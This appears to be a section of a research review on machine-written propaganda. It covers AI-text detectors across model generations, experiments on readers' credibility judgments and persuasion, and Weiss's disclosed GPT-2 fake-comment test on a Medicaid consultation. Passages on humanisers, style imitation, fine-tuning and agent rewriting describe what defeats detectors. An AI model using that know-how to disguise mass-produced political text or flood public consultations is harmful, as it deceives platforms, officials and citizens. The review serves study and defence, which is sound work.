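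Provenance detection remains useful where machine authorship is itself the deception, as when one operator runs hundreds of accounts that pose as independent citizens. The experiments also covered only small falsehoods in otherwise accurate news. A detector could learn more from a campaign that repeats the same claims, but it would then be recognising the campaign's message rather than detecting dishonesty.

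Schuster and colleagues recommended putting more effort into fact-checking and metadata, and a small human test supports the emphasis on fact-checking. One volunteer judged about 100 of the CNN articles from the text alone and scored 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly below the detector's 0.71. A second volunteer, who could look up the facts, scored 0.84.

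## How detectors fared as language models improved

Most of the tests described so far used GPT-2 or models of its time. Researchers have since tested detectors on nearly every later generation of models. These tests show how much accuracy detectors lose when a new model appears and whether they regain it.

### GPT-2 detectors on newer text

OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, which was about 95 percent accurate on GPT-2 text, remained free to download, and researchers still use it for comparison. Nakajima and Mizuno (*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, 2026) tested it on scientific abstracts rewritten by 23 model versions, from GPT-4 in June 2023 to models released in August 2026. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of human abstracts, the detector missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version. Its scores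 separated machine text from human text only slightly better than chance, so a different threshold would not have helped much.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested a similar RoBERTa classifier on everyday writing. They collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020, from sources such as news, blogs, reviews and novels, and had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each write a matching set. Even at its best thresholds, the classifier flagged 31 to 78 percent of human passages as AI-written, depending on the genre. On news, its AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.47, worse than guessing.

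At the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flagged 95 percent of human passages as machine-written, while *Who Writes What* found rates of 3 to 7 percent for GPT-2 detectors on another benchmark. The large gap suggests that the texts or the set-up differed in an important way, so the exact rate is unreliable. Still, neither of the newer tests supports using a GPT-2 detector on current models.

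In January 2023, two months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI released a new classifier that it described as much more reliable than its old detector on text from recent models. In OpenAI's own test, the classifier labelled 26 percent of machine-written texts as likely to be AI-written, along with 9 percent of human texts. At those rates, if 1 percent of posts were machine-written, fewer than 3 percent of the posts it flagged would be machine-written. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy.

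Other companies' detectors were also weak in 2023. According to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence content detection*, Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools that year and found that all were less than 80 percent accurate and that paraphrasing lowered their accuracy.

### DetectGPT and Binoculars

Some researchers looked for methods that would not need retraining for each new generator. DetectGPT, published in 2023, compares a text with altered versions of itself:

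1. A language model calculates the probability of the suspect text.
2. A second model produces many altered versions by replacing short stretches of words.
3. The first model calculates the probability of each altered version.
4. The program measures how far the probability falls, on average, from the original to the altered versions.

Altering a text usually lowers its probability more if a machine wrote it than if a human did, as in the tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues. For example, a machine text might have a log probability of −300 and its altered versions an average of −315, a drop of 15, while a human text might fall from −360 to an average of −363, a drop of 3. The larger drop suggests that a machine wrote the first text.

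DetectGPT identified fake news from a 20-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.95, up from 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method. But it works best with the generator's own probabilities, which a defender usually can't get for a commercial model, and it has to score many versions of each text. Fast-DetectGPT, a later method, takes less computation because it draws alternative words directly from a model's predictions.

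Binoculars, published in 2024, addresses a different problem. An unusual request produces unusual text, which can look human to a detector that can't see the request. Binoculars uses two similar language models, A and B, and calculates

score = (surprise of the text under A) / (surprise of B's predictions under A)

Surprise is the average negative logarithm of the words' probabilities, so improbable words raise it. The denominator estimates how surprising machine-written text would be in the same context. The numbers in the table are invented.

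| Text | Surprise of the text | Surprise of B's predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, ordinary subject | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| Machine, strange subject | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| Person, ordinary subject | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.08 |

A detector that measures only how surprising a text is to a language model can rate machine text on a strange subject as more human than text a person wrote. Dividing the measured surprise by the expected surprise corrects this.

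Neither approach has held up well on recent models. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, had 15 models rewrite passages from mathematical and scientific papers, and set each detector to flag 0.1 percent of human passages. Binoculars caught 10 percent of the prose from ten open models but only 0.2 percent from five leading commercial ones. Fast-DetectGPT caught 15 percent and 1 percent, respectively. Both missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested. These are demanding tests on technical writing, so the methods may do better elsewhere, but changes in generators have still weakened them, even though they were not trained on a particular one.

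### Trained commercial detectors

The most accurate detectors are now classifiers that companies train on very large collections of text and update regularly. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the authors' company, Pangram, trains its detector. The company finds human texts that the detector wrongly flags, has a language model write a "synthetic mirror" of each one, and adds both to the training data. The two texts share a subject and form, so the detector has to learn subtler differences between human and machine writing.

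In the company's own test, covering ten kinds of text and eight models, rival detectors made more than 38 times as many errors. A company can favour its own product by choosing the test texts, and independent comparisons were less encouraging about detectors in general. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of more than six million texts from 11 models, with four sampling settings and 11 kinds of alteration meant to defeat detection, and used it to test 12 detectors, four of them closed-source. Alterations, unfamiliar models, new sampling settings and a penalty that discourages a model from repeating words all easily fooled the detectors.

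A year later, Jabarian and Imas found that three commercial detectors performed much better. The table shows each detector's worst result for any genre, or for any combination of genre and model.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.8% | 2% |
| Originality.ai | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 7% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | 78% | 51% |

Each detector's threshold was chosen using the same passages it was then tested on, which makes all four look more accurate than they are. Even so, the three commercial products did far better than the GPT-2 detector on text from models released six years after GPT-2.

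Epoch AI repeated the test with the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write on similar subjects. When the models were given simple prompts, the detectors missed at most 1 percent of their texts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 4 percent overall and 10 percent of the fiction.

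Detectors also vary widely in how well they recognise human writing. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognised human texts in the Guild's test, while some other detectors got every one wrong.

### Short texts and other languages

Most of these passages were far longer than a typical social media post, but Jabarian and Imas looked separately at passages under 50 words. GPTZero missed 0 to 44 percent of the short machine-written texts, depending on the genre and model. Pangram usually missed less than 4 percent, but it missed 22 percent of the news passages by Claude Opus 4, a figure that seems to be based on only nine passages.

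Pangram's false positive rate on these short texts reached 1.9 percent for Amazon reviews and 2.5 percent for restaurant reviews. At the 1.9 percent rate, if 1 percent of reviews are synthetic, only about a third of flagged reviews are actually synthetic, even when the detector catches nearly every fake. Commercial detectors have improved greatly on short texts since GPT-2, but not enough for a platform to act on a single flag.

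There is little evidence on how well detectors work in languages other than English. Nakajima and Mizuno tested only English. Desai and colleagues left non-English texts out of their false positive rates because they suspected that some involved machine translation. Earlier studies found that detectors flag non-native English writers more often, while Emi and Spero report no such bias in their product. Influence operations use many languages, and the excellent results in English may not carry over to the others.

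### When a new model appears

Nakajima and Mizuno tested whether detectors keep up from one model release to the next, using 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. They had each of 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba summarise the abstracts and expand the summaries into new abstracts. They then trained RoBERTa detectors on different sets of these rewrites, setting the threshold each time to flag 1 percent of human abstracts.

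A detector trained on the same model version that produced the rewrites typically caught 99.9 percent of them. One trained on that version and all earlier versions from the same company caught 99.3 percent. Text of this kind from the newest models therefore still contains clear traces of its origin.

Detectors that had seen only a company's earlier versions also did well, catching at least 85 percent of the rewrites from 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. But they caught 27 percent of those from GPT-5 and 4 percent of those from Muse-Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August 2026. A detector trained only on GPT-4 and never updated caught less than 1 percent of the rewrites from any OpenAI version since GPT-5.

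Detection accuracy holds up through several releases and then collapses at one, rather than declining steadily as models improve. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the versions whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. A defender could get warning of a collapse by comparing word frequencies in a sample from each new model with those of older ones.

Detectors trained on three versions of GPT-5.6 caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites. Retraining only on the new model is therefore not enough, because a platform has to recognise text from old and new models at once. The researchers tried three ways of covering all 23 versions.

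| Method | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, counting a flag from any of them | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| The same detectors, with stricter thresholds | about 1% | about 17% |
| One detector trained on a mixture of all versions | 0.8% | 34% |

If the 23 detectors made unrelated mistakes, together they would flag about 21 percent of human-written abstracts. The actual figure is lower because they often flag the same abstracts, but still far too high for routine use. The mixed detector's training set was at first no larger than those of the single-version detectors, but training it on all the available rewrites didn't solve the problem. These detectors had only 125 million parameters, and larger ones might cover more versions.

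### How the leading detector did on recent models

Several research groups have tested Pangram on recent models, with very different results.

| Test | Text | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, version 3.3.2 | Blogs, fiction and science by three models, simple prompts | 100% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, version 3.3.2 | Abstracts rewritten by 23 versions | 20% to 94% |
| *IdeaLens* (2026), version 4 | Stories by four models from 2026 | 99% to 100% |
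| Huang and colleagues, version 4 | Prose from scientific papers, by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 21% to 25% |
| Desai and colleagues, version 4.1 | 24 collections of mixed documents | 97% |

Detection rates varied more with the kind of text than with the age of the model. Version 4 caught every story by GPT-6 Astra but less than a quarter of the same model's passages for scientific papers. Technical writing follows strict conventions, and the models in these tests had to reproduce particular content, which left them less freedom to write in their usual style.

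A similar effect may help explain Muse-Glimmer's 20 percent figure. Its rewrites were among the closest in meaning to the original abstracts, while GPT-5's were the furthest and the easiest for Pangram to catch. Version 3.3.2 also came out three months before Muse-Glimmer. Political posts leave a writer more freedom than scientific abstracts do, but they are much shorter, so none of these results applies directly to them.

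Pangram rarely flagged human writing in any of these tests. It flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts and none of the 9,687 human-written English documents that Desai and colleagues used. One of the co-authors of that study works at Pangram.

Other trained detectors are less consistent across models. ProseLens, a research detector also tested in *IdeaLens*, caught 99 percent of stories by GPT-5.6 Sol and 83 percent of those by GPT-6 Astra, but only 17 percent of those by Claude Fable 5.1. A platform that tested it only on OpenAI's models would have missed this weakness.

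### How long recovery takes

*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) recorded one failure as it happened. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, the detector Pangram labelled only 34 percent of the model's scientific abstracts as partly or fully machine-written, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Its performance rose sharply after an update in May, so the gap lasted about two months. Pangram reported catching 99.5 percent of GPT-5.4's output at the time. Ren and colleagues suggest that differences in length or prompts might explain the different results. They used access credits from Pangram.

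A two-month delay is long enough for a propagandist to run a campaign around an election. But the delay is sometimes shorter, and Pangram version 4 recognised stories from new models with no delay.

As the earlier cost figures suggest, computing accounts for little of the delay. Nakajima and Mizuno trained each detector on just 3,164 rewrites. Ren and colleagues' small detectors took about 20 minutes to train on one graphics processor. Most of a two-month delay therefore probably comes from noticing the problem, collecting varied text and checking that the update hasn't raised the false positive rate.

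Training a detector on a few hundred passages from a model only partly restores its ability to catch that model's prose. When Huang and colleagues added 269 passages by GPT-6 Astra and 881 by Claude Opus 5.5 to their training data, the share their text detector caught rose from 41 to 55 percent for GPT-6 Astra and from 42 to 47 percent for Claude. A detector that read images of the page improved more, from 22 to 64 percent for GPT-6 Astra and from 27 to 60 percent for Claude. The threshold was so strict that it flagged only about one human passage in 20,000, and each test set had only about 100 machine passages.

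Examples of current human writing may become harder to get than examples from new models. Most developers train on human text from before 2022, because later text might be machine-written. To estimate the effect, Ren and colleagues trained a detector on human abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones. It correctly recognised 86 percent of human sentences from 2010 but only 73 percent of those from 2020. As human writing changes, an outdated detector mislabels more of it as machine-written, and generating more machine text doesn't fix that. The Pangram detector showed no clear sign of this problem on abstracts up to 2025.

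### Paraphrased and disguised text

The results above are for text that nobody had altered to avoid detection. Jabarian and Imas ran every machine-written passage through a commercial "humaniser", a program that rewrites generated text to look human-written. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the passages in most genres. Originality.ai missed around 5 percent of longer texts and up to 21 percent of shorter ones, while Pangram's results barely changed.

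Imitating a particular writer had a larger effect on Pangram. When Epoch AI asked models to copy an author's style, Pangram missed 10 percent of the passages, GPTZero 11 percent and Originality.ai 18 percent. The misses were concentrated in scientific writing, where each product missed about a quarter or more. Fine-tuning models to write like specific authors had a still larger effect. Pangram caught only 3 percent of such models' output in work by Chakrabarty and colleagues, cited by Ren and colleagues. Earlier research had likewise found fine-tuned GPT-2 much harder to detect than the original.

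Ren and colleagues also tested text that an AI agent had rewritten to get past a detector. The rewriting cut Pangram's detection rate on scientific abstracts from 96 to 27 percent. They then simulated a three-round contest, retraining their own detector on all the earlier rewritten text before each new round. Evasion took more attempts in later rounds but still worked, and the retrained detector caught only 49 percent of the final round's machine-written sentences.

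Their alternative, test-time adaptation, adjusts the detector to the texts it is judging. The detector starts with known human texts and an unlabelled batch that may contain both human and machine-written ones. It learns to separate the texts in the batch that differ consistently from the known human ones. This works because texts rewritten in the same way tend to resemble one another, even if each one looks human on its own.

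The adaptive detector caught 99 percent of the machine-written sentences in the final round. But its average accuracy across human and machine-written sentences was 94.4 percent, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the human ones, far too many for judging single posts. The method suits a platform that can collect many posts from one suspected campaign, but it may fail if the propagandist varies the rewriting from post to post.

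### Using general language models as detectors

Until recently, chat models were bad at telling whether a machine had written a text. Desai and colleagues asked 72 models to judge who had written each of 860 documents. GPT-4o (2024) was right 55 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) 94 percent. On the full collection, the best general models matched the detector Pangram without special training for detection.

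Accuracy closely followed the models' general ability, so the progress that improves generators now improves detectors too. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) reports the same pattern across three generations of models. Text from the newest models was the hardest to classify, but accuracy depended more on the detector's generation than on the generator's. The paper's detectors were much weaker overall, averaging 73 percent accuracy on text from Claude Opus 4.7, which was the hardest to classify.

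General models could shorten the delay after a release because they don't need retraining first. Desai and colleagues tested this on 200 stories from after the detectors' training data ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4 percent lower than on other fiction. They also tested 1,000 news articles published after all the models' release dates. The general models gave the same answer as Pangram on 93 to 98 percent of them, though both could be wrong.

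Using a general model as a detector is still expensive for a large platform. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram at its standard price. At the lower rate, checking ten million posts would cost $270,000. Posts are shorter than the documents in the test, but the model also writes an explanation for each verdict, so checking them might not cost much less. A platform could run a cheap detector on every post and use a general model only on posts from suspicious accounts.

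### What the results mean for the claim about speed

Detectors trained on the newest models still catch nearly all unaltered text of a few hundred words, including text from models released in August 2026. This is evidence that generators do not always outpace detectors. The GPT-2 detectors failed because nobody had updated them for newer models.

Detectors often regain accuracy after a new language model is released, but retraining them requires access to the model or a good sample of its output. Defenders have neither when a propagandist has fine-tuned a private model. Deliberate rewriting can also defeat a detector soon after it is retrained, and short posts give even a recently updated detector less evidence.

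Detectors usually catch up with people who paste long, unaltered text from a public model, but those who keep the text short or disguise it still have an advantage. Detection therefore limits what the least skilled users gain, who were expected in 2019 to benefit most from automated text generation.

Checking whole accounts, as in the earlier five-flag example, can make up for many missed posts. In its worst result on the rewritten abstracts, Pangram caught 20 percent of the machine texts, with a false positive rate of 0.02 percent. At those rates, an account with 50 machine-written texts of similar length would get ten flags on average, while 50 texts by a person would have about a 1 percent chance of producing any. This calculation assumes independent errors, and nobody has measured these rates on short political posts.

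## Experiments on whether readers notice and are persuaded

Text that is cheap to generate and escapes detection is of little use to a propagandist if it doesn't affect readers. Researchers have tested whether people can tell that a machine wrote a text, whether they find it credible, and whether it changes their opinions. Results on these three measures often differ, because a reader can find a story credible without changing any opinion, or accept a claim from an article they distrust.

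### The credibility of GPT-2's news stories

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) reported three experiments with GPT-2 in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*. They recruited readers in 2019 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Brundage worked for OpenAI, which gave the team early access to the model.

In one experiment, about 1,500 people read either a New York Times report on the US seizure of a North Korean cargo ship or a story that GPT-2 had written from the report's first one or two sentences. The researchers had discarded the drafts with the most obvious errors or changes of subject. Readers found the remaining stories from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 credible about 66 percent of the time. They found stories from the two larger versions credible around 75 percent of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for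 the real article.

Another experiment tested GPT-2's stories about the ship without human selection. A simple program deleted advertisements, newsletter sign-ups and unfinished last sentences, and 609 people each read one story chosen at random. They rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4 each, and the researchers converted the total to a score out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the 1.5-billion model. The difference between the two largest models could be due to chance.

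A score of 6.91 is equivalent to just under 3 on each four-point scale, where 3 means "somewhat", so the typical reader found an unselected story from the largest model somewhat believable. Nobody in this experiment read a human-written article, so it didn't measure how far unselected GPT-2 text fell short of real news. The scores also can't be compared directly with the 66 and 75 percent for hand-picked stories, because readers were asked different questions.

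The largest model's small advantage came mainly from its best stories. Nineteen of about 200 readers gave its stories full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. A propagandist who picked the best drafts would benefit from using the largest model, but one who posted everything unread would gain little.

Many readers said they couldn't follow the logic of the story, and one noted that it described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but none wrote that the author might not be human. Kreps and McCain add in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that readers could notice grammatical or factual errors and still conclude that a story was authentic.

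These readers may have been harder to fool than the general public. More than half had a college degree, compared with about a third of Americans, and the team found in a separate experiment that graduates were generally less likely to believe the stories.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cited the scores in November 2019 as evidence that people find GPT-2's output "convincing". The scores show only that people found the stories plausible, not that the stories persuaded anyone.

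### Extremism experts and frequent users of chatbots

Extremist writing should be harder to imitate than news because each movement has its own slang and references. Stephane Baele and colleagues tested whether specialists could recognise imitations. They used a fine-tuned GPT-3, according to *AI Extremism* (Baele and Brace, 2024), so the results don't show that GPT-2 could have fooled the same people.

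*Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, a guide to the work from CREST, a British security research centre, reports that much of the output was immediately recognisable as junk. Most of the rest became credible only after someone who knew the movement's language made small corrections, such as fixing geographical mistakes. Longer texts needed more correction.

The researchers then surveyed academics who had published peer-reviewed work on the language of ISIS or of incels, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. The academics first judged whether each text came from the movement, without knowing that a machine had written some of them. They attributed fake ISIS paragraphs to ISIS 87 percent of the time, one percentage point more often than genuine ones. Once told that some texts were machine-written, the academics did only slightly better than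 guessing and had little confidence in their answers.

The 87 percent figure shows that the fakes had the right style. The academics had no reason to consider a machine author before the warning, so the results after it are better evidence about detection. The published study, *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, concludes that the texts were highly credible, but it measured scholars' judgments, not the reactions of potential recruits.

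*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment in which Spitale and colleagues showed tweets to 697 people in five English-speaking countries. The participants couldn't distinguish GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. They were also slightly worse at recognising false tweets written by GPT-3 (scoring 0.89) than false tweets written by people (0.92).

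Experience of using language models for writing turned out to matter more than knowledge of the subject. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, hired people to judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were written by humans or by models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. Those who often used language models for writing were very good at this, even without training or feedback on their answers. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. They outperformed most of the automatic detectors tested, including on text that the researchers had paraphrased or "humanised" to avoid detection.

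When asked to explain their decisions, these readers relied heavily on words that language models overuse, but they also noticed more complex features of the writing that are hard for a program to assess. The students who judged GPT-2 text for Ippolito and colleagues did much worse, probably in large part because they had far less practice than regular chatbot users.

The result doesn't show that many social media users will notice machine-written propaganda, because Russell and colleagues' readers had whole articles and knew they were looking for machine text. A platform could hire people like them to check suspicious posts, but having five people check each of the 590,000 flagged posts in the earlier cost example would raise the cost from about $147,000 to about $740,000.

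Readers may be persuaded by a message even when they know AI wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues found that telling people AI had written a political message did not make it less persuasive, as described in PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*.

### From credibility to persuasion

Kreps and colleagues tested both credibility and opinions in their largest single survey, of 1,506 people. The stories were about a caravan of Central American migrants travelling towards the US border. Some participants read a real article from the left-leaning HuffPost, the Associated Press or the right-leaning Fox News. Others read a GPT-2 story based on the opening of one of these articles, either alone or below a warning that it might contain false information and AI-generated content.

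The researchers used the best of 20 drafts, as judged by two people. Even so, one of the chosen stories referred to law enforcement officers inside NASA.

Democrats generally found the stories less credible than Republicans did, and the warning lowered Democrats' trust more. The warning also had more effect on people who read news online at least once a day. But opinions on extending the border wall were much the same whichever version people had read, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against. From the experiments as a whole, Kreps and colleagues concluded that exposure to GPT-2's text "does little to change individuals' policy views".

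This is weaker evidence against persuasion than it may seem. Everyone in the caravan experiment read a story about the caravan, so the experiment compared versions of the story without testing whether reading any story changed opinions. GPT-2 was also continuing news reports, with no instruction to argue for a position, and few Americans in 2019 were undecided about the wall. A propagandist might have more success with a specific claim about an unfamiliar subject.

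*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested such claims. The researchers took six articles of 151 to 308 words from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia. One article claimed that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and another that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall. The researchers then had GPT-3 write three new articles on each subject, giving it one or two sentences from the original and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style.

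In December 2021, 8,221 US adults each read articles on two of the six subjects. They also answered questions about the other four without reading anything, and those answers served as the comparison.

| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the subject | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
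| GPT-3, with instructions edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with edited instructions and only the best article on each subject | 52.7% |

GPT-3's unselected articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, about five-sixths of the effect of the real propaganda. Discarding the two articles that missed the intended point, or editing the instructions, made the difference from the real propaganda statistically insignificant. The 52.7 percent figure for the best articles is probably too high, because the researchers chose those articles using the same survey answers that they used to measure the effect, and some may have done well by chance. A propagandist would have to test the articles or guess which would work best.

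Sixteen of GPT-3's 18 articles made the intended claim, so a propagandist would have to read about 1.1 drafts to get one usable article. A propagandist using GPT-2 would have had to read at least five, based on the selection rate in the Cornell team's ship experiment.

Readers did not need to trust an article to be influenced by it. Only 38.7 percent found the original propaganda trustworthy, yet it nearly doubled agreement with its claims. Most readers found the hand-picked GPT-2 stories credible, but their policy views hardly changed. The 2019 credibility scores are therefore a poor guide to how persuasive GPT-2 would have been.

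The two teams also asked for different kinds of opinion. Goldstein and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with a statement that an article had just made, often about something they had probably never considered. Some may have just repeated what they had read. Changing someone's view of immigration policy is harder, and a 19-point effect on agreement with an unfamiliar factual claim is weak evidence about how propaganda would affect votes.

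A later survey experiment, described in *Generative propaganda*, compared articles that a Russian-backed website published before and after its operators adopted AI. The comparison included only articles about the war in Ukraine, so that a change of subject would not distort the result. Dolan (2025) reports in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that the switch to AI did not make the articles less credible or persuasive.

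### Conversations with newer models

GPT-2 could continue a text but was not built to hold a conversation. Chatbots can answer a reader's objections, and researchers have since tested how much this adds to their persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference between their average rating afterward and that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

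| Model | Effect of one conversation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 points |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 points |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 points |

These points measure how far average opinion moved along the scale, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages of people who agreed in the GPT-3 experiment.

A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, a difference of 2.9 points. For GPT-4.5, the gain was 52 percent, or 3.6 points. Both results imply that the written message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. This figure is more relevant to a propagandist who publishes posts and articles without replying to readers.

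Talking to GPT-4o initially moved opinion by about 10 points. A month later, roughly 4 points, or about 40 percent of the effect, remained, which is substantial for a conversation that took nine minutes on average.

Larger models were only modestly more persuasive, with ten times as much computing in training adding about 1.6 points on average. The two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by more than that because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model with eight billion parameters more persuasive by having a second program choose the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn. Its effect rose from about 6 to 9 points, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore get much of the persuasive power of a leading commercial model from one that no company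 can monitor.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. These results suggest that personalised propaganda works little better than a general message, even if language models have made it affordable, as *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* predicted.

Models told to concentrate on supplying facts moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which would matter less to a propagandist than to an honest campaigner. GPT-2 would probably have been bad at this kind of persuasion because it often failed to keep the facts it invented consistent from one paragraph to the next.

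People who change their opinion in a survey may not act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behaviour as well as attitudes in large experiments across a range of political topics, and found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour too. This partly answers the doubt about surveys, but participants still had to have the conversation first.

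### Reaching readers outside a survey

People in these experiments saw the text because researchers paid them to take part. Goldstein and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed an attention check at the start or finished the survey in under three minutes. Many of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were interested once they had started, since they could collect their fee after two exchanges but continued for seven on average. But they had already agreed to take part, while a social media user can scroll past a post in a second.

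Suppose a propagandist wants to influence a million people, and one in 1,000 reads a GPT-3 article as attentively as the survey participants did. An effect of 19.1 percentage points would persuade about 190 of those 1,000 readers. If 40 percent of the effect lasted a month, as it did after the conversations with GPT-4o, about 76 would still agree with the claim. Agreement across the million would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points.

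The result depends almost entirely on the share of people who read the article, which is an invented figure, and much less on the quality of the writing. The original propaganda would have persuaded about 230 of the 1,000 readers, 39 more than GPT-3's version. Doubling the audience for GPT-3's article would persuade another 190. A propagandist with a fixed budget might therefore do better to save money on writers and spend it on distribution.

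The objection is a good reason not to treat survey effects as forecasts of an election result. It is a weaker argument against the premise that machine-written text works well enough to be useful, because human-written propaganda has the same difficulty reaching readers, and GPT-3's articles persuaded survey participants nearly as well as the human-written propaganda did.

### Volume and false consensus

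Each participant in the GPT-3 experiment read only one article on a subject. Goldstein and colleagues argue that their results may therefore underestimate the danger, since a propagandist could use AI to produce many articles that make the same point in different words. Readers might think the articles came from independent sources, and the varied wording would make the campaign harder to detect. The argument is plausible, but the experiment didn't test whether a tenth article adds as much as the first. More articles can't persuade someone who already agrees after reading one, although repetition might make the effect last longer.

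A campaign may also succeed without changing anyone's mind. Kreps and McCain, writing for Brookings, point out that Russia's Internet Research Agency tried in 2016 to deepen existing views, not to change them. They add that a propagandist can produce so much noise that citizens stop listening to the news. An experiment that measures movement towards a particular opinion would miss both effects.

Fake comments can also persuade by creating a false consensus. Someone who sees 200 comments supporting a claim may conclude that most people accept it, even after reading only a few. The individual comments can be short and unremarkable, so even GPT-2 might have been good enough to write them. Adkins and Hibbard feared this use most in 2019, and experiments with single articles or conversations don't test it.

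But a sudden increase in volume can attract attention. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned a language model on posts from a racist internet forum and had a bot post its output there. Baele and Brace write that genuine users couldn't understand why the forum had suddenly become so popular.

That forum let people post anonymously. On a network where each comment appears under a named account, faking 200 supporters also requires many accounts, and machine writing does not make accounts cheaper.

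## What investigators found in real influence operations

When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, it still reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. By monitoring public forums, OpenAI could learn little about state agencies, which could run a downloaded copy of GPT-2 on their own computers. Its finding therefore didn't rule out discreet misuse.

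The influence operations that investigators have since documented used models later than GPT-2. The best evidence of what a propagandist could have done with GPT-2 comes from an experiment on a real government website.

### GPT-2 in a Medicaid consultation

US federal agencies invite public comments on proposed rules and must consider the relevant ones. In 2017, one agency received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all content equally. Programs had written most of them by swapping synonyms into template sentences, and researchers could later identify these comments by their shared structure. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss tested whether generating comments with GPT-2 would remove that clue.

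Weiss chose a consultation on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The plan included work requirements, and other states had already consulted the public on similar requirements. Weiss fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on 18,896 comments from those earlier consultations and used it to generate about 179,000 new ones. Weiss then read 2,082 of the generated comments and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.

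A program submitted all 1,001 comments between 26 and 30 October 2019, and the website accepted every one. They made up 55 percent of the 1,810 comments in the consultation. Weiss put the cost at less than $100.

The website reacted once, apparently by blocking the network address that the first 897 comments came from. It accepted the other 104 from different addresses. The block was based on the comments' source, not their wording, and came after about 90 percent of them had arrived.

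Weiss then asked 108 people who had shown they could recognise obvious machine text to judge whether comments from the consultation came from a human or a bot. They were right 49.6 percent of the time, no better than guessing. They recognised only 31 percent of GPT-2's comments and attributed a third of the human comments to a bot, often because of typing errors or leftover text from a form letter.

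On the first working day after the consultation closed, Weiss told the agency about the comments and withdrew them all. Each carried a short tag so that officials could find it. If Weiss had not disclosed the comments, they would probably have stayed in the public record.

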